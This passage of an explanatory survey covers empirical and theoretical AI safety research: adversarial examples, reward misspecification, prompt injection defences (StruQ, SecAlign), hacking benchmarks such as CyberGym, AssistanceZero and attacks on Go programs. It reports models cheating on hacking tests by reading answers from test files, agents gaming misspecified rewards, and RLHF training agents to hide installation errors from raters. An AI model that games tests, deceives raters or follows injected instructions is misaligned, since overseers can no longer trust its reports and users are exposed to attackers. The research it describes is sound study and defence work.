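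The setting favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifier's weights, and they cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the picture. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier read "45" in about 70% of cases, though it still failed to recognise a stop sign in about 90%. A car also needs a detector to find signs in a street scene before they can be labelled. After Song's team had shared its data, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such signs did not yet fool standard detectors. By December 2017, Song's team had improved its attack enough to fool a detector. None of these experiments used the complete driving software of a real car, so they showed a weakness in one component but not how often it would cause a crash.

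### Photographs that need no attacker

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Most of its pictures are clear close-ups. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Song suspected that classifiers that scored well on them still had serious weaknesses, and looked for ordinary, unaltered photographs that would expose those weaknesses.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents the resulting test, ImageNet-A. For the dragonfly category, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs and removed every one that ResNet-50, a widely used network, could recognise, which left 8,925. Software cut these to a more varied list of 1,452, from which graduate students picked 80 clear pictures. The finished set has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories, chosen so that mistaking one category for another would be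 a serious error, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A pictures correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same categories, and the researchers estimated that their graduate students got about 90% on ImageNet-A. The researchers had picked pictures that this kind of network gets wrong, so the ResNet-50 score alone proves little. But networks with other designs failed on the same pictures, which is more telling. One called DenseNet-121 also scored about 2%. Many of the mistakes came from the background. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They labelled successive pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

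Hendrycks and colleagues then tried the available remedies.

| Change to the model or its training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to tiny alterations | 1.68% |
| CutMix, which pastes parts of training pictures into one another | 7.3% |
| About ten times more labelled training data | 11.41% |
| A deeper network with redesigned internal blocks | 22.4% |
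| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

The standard defence against attackers slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a model can become robust to one kind of unusual input without becoming robust to another. Training on most of ImageNet-A didn't improve accuracy on the rest. Changing the network's design helped most, and the researchers called this a promising path.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" was right that better model designs would help. The transformer, a late addition to the paper, dated from 2020. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, classified 77% of ImageNet-A correctly. Scale and better designs eliminated most of the errors, which specialised robustness training had barely reduced.

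A companion set, ImageNet-O, holds 2,000 pictures of things outside the categories a classifier was trained to recognize. Classifiers should have low confidence on these pictures, but they gave wrong labels with high confidence, and using low confidence to detect the pictures worked about as well as chance. Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about things its designer never considered, whereas ImageNet-O measures whether a classifier's confidence can be used to detect such things.

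### More capable agents and worse results

Larger networks did better on ImageNet-A, but they can do more harm when their objective is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used the Lavaland environment to show how a robot that follows a misspecified reward can end in disaster, and had proposed a remedy. Steinhardt's group asked how the problem changes as the agent becomes more capable.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four existing simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they chose a "true" reward to stand for what the designer wanted, and wrote one or more flawed substitutes, nine in all. The flaws were of three types, which they illustrated with traffic:

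- A wrong weighting includes the right things but undervalues one, for instance by barely penalising the hard acceleration that raises carbon emissions.
- A wrong measure replaces one idea of success with another, such as average speed instead of average journey time.
- A wrong scope measures only part of the system, so that a city watching its highways pushes congestion onto local streets.

They trained agents on the substitute reward and scored them on the true one. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

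The clearest failure happened where cars from a slip road joined a highway. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its reward was the average speed of all traffic, although the true aim was short journeys. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road permanently. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but average journey time got much worse because the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

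In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these, the fall was abrupt and the agents' behaviour changed in kind. Pan and colleagues called these shifts "phase transitions", after sudden physical changes such as freezing. In the epidemic simulation, for example, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward also counted the political cost of imposing strict rules before the public saw signs of an outbreak.

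Some of these failures depend heavily on what the researchers called the true reward. The larger glucose agents did reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as their reward intended. They count as failures because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, and their extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided. A patient with good insurance might well choose the larger agent. Bigger networks were also harmless in some cases. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible was aligned with the game score, because the more capable agents passed more checkpoints.

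Checking that the substitute reward rises and falls with the true one would catch only some failures. It would have caught the problem with the average-speed reward on the slip road, where the correlation was negative. But in most of the cases tested, the correlation was strongly positive, and some of the agents in those cases still exploited the difference between the two rewards.

Pan and colleagues also introduced a benchmark for detection, Polynomaly. A detector is given one agent that people have checked and trust, and must classify whether another agent is behaving badly, without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared the actions the two agents would take in the same situations. A detector ranked a bad agent above an acceptable one 88.9% of the time on the best task and 45.2% on the worst, which is no better than guessing. Every detector did poorly on at least one task.

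Steinhardt's group also suggested a remedy close to CHAI's, which was to train an agent against a distribution of possible rewards so that it cannot overfit to one. CHAI started with such a distribution and derived the agent's behaviour from it, whereas Steinhardt's group was looking for ways to fix bad behaviour and listed the distribution as one to try.

The 2022 agents were small and lived in simulations. Since then, the same issue has become important for language models, whose developers often train them on human judgements of their answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the reward for answer z to prompt x as

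r(x, z) = α q(x, z) + (1 − α) s(x, z).

Here q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the judges happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is how well the reward matches the aim. If α is 0.5 and s measures how confident the tone is, a careful answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.45, while a worse but bolder one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.5 gets 0.55, so training favours the worse answer. The paper also constructs an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked accurate beforehand, much as in the simulations with positive correlations.

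Current models also exploit tests directly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises and had all 1,518 attempts audited. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test system's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Explicit warnings cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning.

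### The four problem areas of 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda that Steinhardt helped write in 2016, organised its problems around an imaginary cleaning robot. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI, divided the field into four areas.

| Area | Aim | Examples | Nearest work at CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
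| Robustness | Models that withstand attackers and rare events | A stop sign printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer | Plaut's research on unfamiliar inputs |
| Monitoring | Detecting misuse, unreliable predictions and unexpected abilities | A face recognition system that admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery | Little in the founding papers |
| Alignment | Models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely | A recommender system that maximises clicks at the expense of wellbeing | Assistance games, the off-switch game |
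| Systemic safety | Using machine learning to reduce risks in a model's surroundings | Repairing insecure software, forecasting for political leaders | Little in the founding papers |

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2016 agenda mostly covered robustness and alignment, and that the later agenda widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

Nearly all of CHAI's founding concerns fall under alignment. The agenda cites the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper as a way to learn goals that are hard to specify. It cites *The Off-Switch Game* twice, once on agents that take account of their ignorance of the true objective and once on the danger that an agent will try to preserve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues thus accepted CHAI's questions, but treated them as a few items in one of the field's four areas, alongside such projects as training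 models to predict what people find pleasant. ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, was an early attempt at this kind of value learning. They wrote for researchers who run experiments, and gave no separate place to proofs about ideal agents.

Their best argument against treating alignment separately from robustness applies to machines that learn their objectives. Suppose one neural network estimates how much people would like an outcome, and a second is trained to raise that estimate. The second network is rewarded for finding outcomes that the first wrongly scores as excellent, just as the software in the sticker example searched for ways to fool the sign classifier. A learned objective therefore has to be robust to attack, even if nobody outside the system wants to attack it. The same problem arises in assistance games once a neural network has to represent the probability distribution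 over what people want, and the founding theory offers little guidance on making that network reliable.

In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They cited, among other papers, one from 2018 in which Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about defences that give "a false sense of security". They also wrote that a model trained for hacking could sharply lower the skill needed for a cyberattack, but called the severity of that risk speculative. Scores on Berkeley's own hacking tests have since shown that its severity is no longer speculative.

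### A cooperative human and a hostile stranger

An assistance game has only two players, a human and a machine. The human may be forgetful or clumsy but isn't trying to trick the machine.

Security researchers add a third player, an attacker, to the game between human and machine. In a prompt injection, the attacker might be a stranger whose email tells the user's assistant to forward private documents. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Being uncertain about the user's goals would not protect a machine that mistook the stranger's words for the user's, because it would be updating its beliefs correctly on false evidence. CHAI researchers have also used this approach, to attack strong Go programs, but the center's founding papers assume that the machine can tell which actions are the human's.

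Wagner's group has tried to train models to distinguish instructions from data. *StruQ* (2024), short for "structured queries", gives the application two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data such as emails and web pages. A filter marks the two parts before they reach the model, in a way that text in the data cannot imitate. The group trains the model on examples in which the data contain an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. *StruQ* stopped a wide range of injections written by hand, but it was weaker against attackers who used software to search for effective wording, as Eykholt and colleagues had done for stickers.

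*SecAlign* (2024), also from Wagner's group, changed the training by showing the model two answers to each injected input, a good one that follows the user and a bad one that follows the attacker. Training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. In two tests, automatically optimised attacks succeeded against an undefended model 89% and 97% of the time. Such attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ. The researchers took this as a hint that language models may be easier to secure against injection than image classifiers have been against adversarial examples.

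Later tests were less encouraging. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used other benchmarks to test models that the Berkeley researchers had released. Both defended models did about as well as the undefended one when judges chose the better of two answers, as in the original papers, but they were less useful on other tasks. Attacks on the StruQ model succeeded between 7% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the benchmark, so StruQ gives little assurance against an attacker who can choose the method.

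Even with a perfect defence of this kind, an email assistant could misinterpret the user's own instructions. It needs the defence to establish who is speaking, and then an assistance game to work out what that person wants.

### CyberGym

Wagner's defences are meant to protect models from attack. Song's benchmarks, of which CyberGym is the best known, mostly concern models that people could use to carry out attacks or to find weaknesses before attackers do.

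*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 security flaws from 188 open-source projects, including widely used software for encryption, video and networking. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found the flaws by feeding programs large numbers of random inputs, and the projects' developers had since fixed them. In the main test, an AI agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The agent can try an input, see what happens and revise it.

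The benchmark scores the agent automatically by running its input on the program before and after the repair. The input must crash the old version, which shows that it triggers a flaw, but not the repaired version, which shows that it triggers the intended flaw. Causing a crash falls well short of taking over a computer, but it is still difficult. A typical project in the set has over 1,100 files and nearly 390,000 lines of code, and human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

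There are four levels of difficulty:

- Level 0 provides only the code, so the agent has to find a flaw for itself.
- Level 1, the main test, adds the description.
- Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the program crashed.
- Level 3 adds the repair.

Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning, had the best result on the full set in the 2025 paper, at 17.9%. On a random sample of 300 flaws, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% with extended reasoning. The older GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% at Level 0. Models that specialised in ordinary programming scored 2% or less.

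The agents also found flaws they had not been asked to find. Some of their inputs crashed the repaired versions too, which led the researchers to 18 incomplete repairs and several unknown flaws. The researchers then ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects. In total, they confirmed 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and reported them to the developers. GPT-5, which had scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark when it reasoned at length, found 22 new flaws, while GPT-4.1 found 7. This is some evidence that the scores reflect practical skill, though it comes from only two models.

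Scores have risen quickly since then. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% in April 2026, from one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. This is best compared with the 17.9% from 2025, since the 22.0% came from the smaller sample, though the newer model had the benefit of extended reasoning. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, according to Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026).

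Part of the rise could come from memorisation, because every flaw in CyberGym became public before late April 2025 and newer models' training data may have included the reports or repairs. Wang and colleagues tested four of their models on flaws from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no significant difference, but they did not test models trained later. Memorised repairs can hardly explain the whole rise, though, because the agent still has to build an input that triggers the flaw.

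High scores have made CyberGym, the main test, less useful. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that scores have reached a noisy ceiling, where a difference of a few points may only show that a developer tuned its system to the test. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported the same problem across the field.

Berkeley researchers responded with harder tests. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. Berkeley led the collaboration behind it, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with various protections switched on or off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reached 48.5% by November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*,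 which also reported that OpenAI was restricting access to the model. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) instead extends the original benchmark from discovering flaws to repairing them.

### The dispute over benchmarks

A benchmark like CyberGym may help to create the danger it measures. It offers more than a thousand realistic problems with automatic scoring, which a developer could use to train a better hacking agent. Wang and colleagues also list ways to improve the agents, such as better reasoning over long texts and specialised security tools. Steinhardt and Hendrycks were more cautious in 2021, recommending that researchers favour "clearly defensive" methods because attack and defence might come to require different skills. Reproducing vulnerabilities, the task CyberGym sets, is not clearly defensive.

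The same agenda also supports releasing CyberGym. It urged large research groups to scan their models for hazardous abilities, because nobody can deploy a model safely without knowing what it can do. Companies now report CyberGym results when they release models. Wang and colleagues admit that their work could help attackers as well as defenders, but they used only flaws that developers had repaired at least three months earlier. The OSS-Fuzz records were already public, so a company that wanted such a training set could have built one. Withholding CyberGym would have delayed that company somewhat and left everyone else less informed.

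Benchmarks can also reward defence, which *CyberGym-E2E* gives as a reason for including repairs. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led project with Song among its authors, tested agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Other agents were about equally good at both. These results are encouraging for defenders, but a repair still has to be installed on every computer that needs it, and an attacker needs only one that is still exposed.

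The reply is weaker for a benchmark on which every larger model scores better. ImageNet-A exposed a real fault, but general progress in computer vision then removed most of it. A researcher who had spent those years raising ImageNet-A scores would have had trouble showing that the work improved safety more than bigger models would have anyway. This objection applies less to the reward experiments, because the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues built this distinction into their agenda, which concentrates on cases where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety or make safety problems harder.

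Even a good score can be hard to interpret. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the main hacking benchmarks and concludes that they do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of the same tests. The cheating that Kouremetis found also inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

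CHAI's approach has its greatest advantage with failures that no existing model shows. Someone who had tested only the small traffic agents would have seen cars merge normally, with no reason to expect that larger agents would park on the slip road. Pan and colleagues themselves wrote that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. A theorem about an assistance game holds for a machine of any ability, provided that the machine and the person fit the assumptions, and the programming error Carey described shows how much depends on that condition.

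The empirical groups respond by looking inside models for signs of a change before it affects behaviour, and by testing the detectors in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested planting hidden functions in a model to see whether a detector finds them. This test measures how well the detector finds the kinds of flaw researchers thought to plant.

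## Assistance games and provable safety put to the test, 2019 to 2026

CHAI's founding papers tested assistance games with simulated people on small problems involving grid maps and paperclips. Progress toward larger problems was slow. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) reported only "first forays into assistance games with real humans" and described the work as still in its first phase.

Companies meanwhile settled on another way to train assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, objected that a model can fool its raters and that training then rewards the deception. The model also earns its score one answer at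 a time, so training gives it little incentive to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, and asking a question now can increase the reward later. But nobody had solved an assistance game large enough to be useful.

### Why large games were out of reach

One obstacle was computation, because the robot has to keep a probability for every possible goal and work out how each action might change what it learns. Malik and colleagues had removed one exponential factor in 2018, but planning was still too slow to do while someone waited. Researchers had therefore kept to games with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

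The other obstacle was predicting human behavior. In RLHF, people only supply ratings, but to solve an assistance game, the designers also need a model of how a person will respond to whatever the robot does. If the model is wrong, the robot may cooperate well with its simulated partner but badly with real people.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, a CHAI alumnus now at Princeton, avoid the heavy computation by looking for games with a shortcut. In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B can take the next block at the side or on top. As in the coffee example, a robot that assumes the person is ignoring it learns too little from her move. If it was more than two-thirds sure of B beforehand, it finishes B whatever she does.

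Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead works out how such a naive robot would interpret each move, and which move a person who knew this would choose. A block at the side then means A and a block on top means B. They proved that one round of this reasoning gives the optimal solution, but only for games in which the players can match each goal to its own move. Players can't do this when building a house, because there are far more possible designs than opening moves.

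### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw's team, which included Russell and Dragan, built its test in a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house to be built. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, though few are legal at any moment. Both earn a point when an action brings the building one step closer to the blueprint, and both lose a point when one takes it a step further away.

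The researchers took the blueprints from an existing collection of houses and kept some of the houses back for testing. They estimated that there were about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant can help with some jobs, such as digging the foundations, when it knows very little about the house, but others, such as adding the final decorations, require specific knowledge.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but as an assistant that could not see it, it learned to do almost nothing. Its score depended on the person's actions as well as its own, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint often lost a point, so the clearest signal early in training was to leave the blocks alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its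 own actions helped slightly. The researchers warned that this misspecified reward, which they had introduced to make training easier, could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by exploring a tree of possible moves before choosing one. This kind of search has to know what will happen after each move and how much reward it will bring. In an assistance game, what happens next depends partly on the person, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. So AssistanceZero trains one neural network to produce four outputs:

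- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a probability for each type of block at every position, which is its guess at the blueprint;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The search uses the guesses about the blueprint and the person to simulate the results of each move. During training, the assistant alternates between playing many games using the search and updating the network, which learns from those games to copy the search's choices and to predict rewards, blueprints and human actions.

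The guess at the blueprint represents value uncertainty in a form that a computer can handle. The network stores ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The assistant performed just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computing time during the test.

The project also tested the founding papers' model of people as reward maximisers who make occasional mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two simulated people to build houses efficiently, but both predicted real people's actions poorly. After three minutes they had completed about 80% of a house, while real people had completed 25%. Other simulated people, trained to imitate recordings of five volunteers, predicted individual actions much better, but their small errors accumulated and they built too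 slowly. The best compromise, which combined imitation with planning, had completed 75% of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The researchers used it to train their final assistant.

They compared this assistant with two others trained much as AI products usually are. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint and acted only when it was confident, much as GitHub Copilot completes a programmer's code. The other started from the same network and then learned to copy an expert human assistant through supervised fine-tuning, the stage that normally comes before RLHF.

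| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Copilot-style prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
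| Imitation and planning | Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

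This is good evidence that a machine can plan under enormous uncertainty about a person's goal. It is weaker evidence on whether assistance games are safer than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF comparison. They thought raters would struggle to judge an action as small as a single step to the left. The experiment also avoided the problem of a prior that excludes the truth, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and a house either matches its blueprint or doesn't.

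For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each chat message as an action, giving a simulated user a hidden task, and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed it. Fooling the user would then earn no reward, and asking questions would help. The assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Hidden software tests, which they propose for a coding assistant, would be harder to exploit.

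### What unlimited data cannot reveal

In Minecraft, the researchers had the blueprint of every training house, so they could check the network's guesses. There is no such record of what people want in general, so a machine has to infer it from evidence such as demonstrations or ratings. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) asked how much a machine could learn from such evidence if it had unlimited data.

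Several reward functions often fit the same data exactly. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the machine needs to compute from R, such as the best plan. If the true reward is R*, the machine could learn any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). This is harmless if every such R′ also gives g(R′) = g(R*).

One harmless case is called potential shaping. It changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

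R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount factor. The machine in effect earns a bonus for entering each state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole journey the bonuses cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the best route stays the same.

Other changes to the reward are harmless only in the environment where the data was collected. If a step is impossible there, its reward can take any value without affecting the data, but that value matters if the machine later moves somewhere the step is possible. This is why Alice's robot would not have learned anything about lava from more maps of dirt and grass.

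Suppose a rater prefers one sequence of events to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in their total reward and β is how reliable she is. If β is 1 and she picks the first sequence 73% of the time, its total reward is about 1 higher than the second's. With enough comparisons, a machine can work out the difference in total reward between any two sequences, and that determines the best plan. This is possible because she sometimes makes mistakes, and how often she makes them shows how close the choice was. The result assumes that the formula describes her correctly and that she sees everything that happened.

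### A rater who sees part of the work

People who rate AI agents often don't see everything the agents see and do. An agent may read web pages that the user never opens or run commands whose output nobody reads. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues, again including Russell and Dragan, worked out what RLHF does in this situation.

Their main example is an agent that installs software. It can run the installation normally, in which case any error appears in a log, or add a short instruction that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, either the agent never tried or it failed and hid the error.

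Suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing normally is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average. Installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so the agent should install normally. But if the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she values the empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, and hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. RLHF then trains the agent to hide errors. It would train the agent to install normally only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths.

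Lang and colleagues describe deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes people overestimate its work more than they would with the best agent, and scores higher as a result. The opposite mistake is overjustification, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did well. If a rater is too suspicious of a log with little output, the agent learns to produce long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

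They proved that, in their model, if each state always produces the same observation and RLHF prefers a suboptimal agent to an optimal one, the preferred agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the formula above, except that she judges by what she believes happened. They acknowledge that real people don't follow the formula, but expect real problems to be at least as bad.

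A natural remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the rater can see and is likely to believe. This led to the right action in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong one, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so only the average value of the two can be inferred from the ratings. A reward function that strongly favours hiding errors would fit the ratings just as well.

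Assistance games can fail in the same way. RLHF can itself be treated as an assistance game in which the person's only actions are ratings. A robot that was wrong about what its owner could see would also misinterpret her behaviour, however carefully it tracked its uncertainty.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

CHAI researchers also attacked finished systems, much as Song and Wagner did. In 2020 Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at CHAI, worked with Russell and others to train simulated robots that beat their opponents by confusing them. The opponents weren't very good, so a stronger player might not have had this weakness.

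Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. They trained an adversary by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this adversary used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

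The ring attack won less often when KataGo searched more before each move. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 steps of search, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with 10 million steps, which can take over an hour a move on good home equipment, it lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly enough for amateurs to beat it, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings of stones. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected that estimate only one move before losing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make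 a human professional unbeatable.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 steps of search, still by capturing rings.

By then, Gleave had moved to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, where he and others tested three kinds of defence. They judged each by training new adversaries against it, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of little use (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

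| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

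The 91% win rate came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other attacks were variations on the ring attack that look much the same to people. The vision transformer had the same weakness even though it had never trained against KataGo, so the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, in which a program trains only against itself.

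The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after nine rounds of retraining won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps instead of 512. The researchers found that defending against any one attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as the retraining. They suggested finding attacks with less computation, training against a varied population of opponents, and using defences that update during an attack, an idea Wagner had worked on.

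These experiments don't depend on assistance games or a theory of human preferences, but CHAI used the result to argue for its theoretical programme. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) wrote that CHAI researchers had beaten the Go programs with "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". He thought this illustrated why it isn't enough for an AI system to seem to work. He wanted proof that it would work in a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones, and thought nobody could prove this for a large neural network trained to perform a task by unknown principles.

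The experiments support the first half of this argument well. KataGo was far better than people on average, and years of public use had not exposed a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit. The experiments don't show that a program built from better-understood parts could play as well, or that anyone could prove it had no such weakness.

### What "provably beneficial" would require

In the 2022 progress report, Russell claimed only that machines built on his principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions". He explained why he wanted a stronger guarantee in his testimony to the US Senate, which CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces. He described his research problem as how people can forever keep power over machines that will become more powerful than people. A low failure rate is not very reassuring on that timescale,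 because even a rare failure will happen eventually.

A full proof of safety would have to connect what people want, how they behave, how the machine learns, the software that carries out the learning and the computer that runs it. An error in any of these could make the rest worthless. Assistance games deal with the first three. For the other two, Russell proposed "well-founded AI" in *Safe AI* (2023). Its programs would run on verified software and consist of parts with precise meanings, so that engineers could derive the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. His main example is probabilistic programming languages, in which a programmer states what is uncertain and the computer works out the probabilities.

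He also wanted to stop people from running unsafe AI. Computers would run only programs that carried a proof or certificate of safety, and those programs would run only on computers that checked for one.

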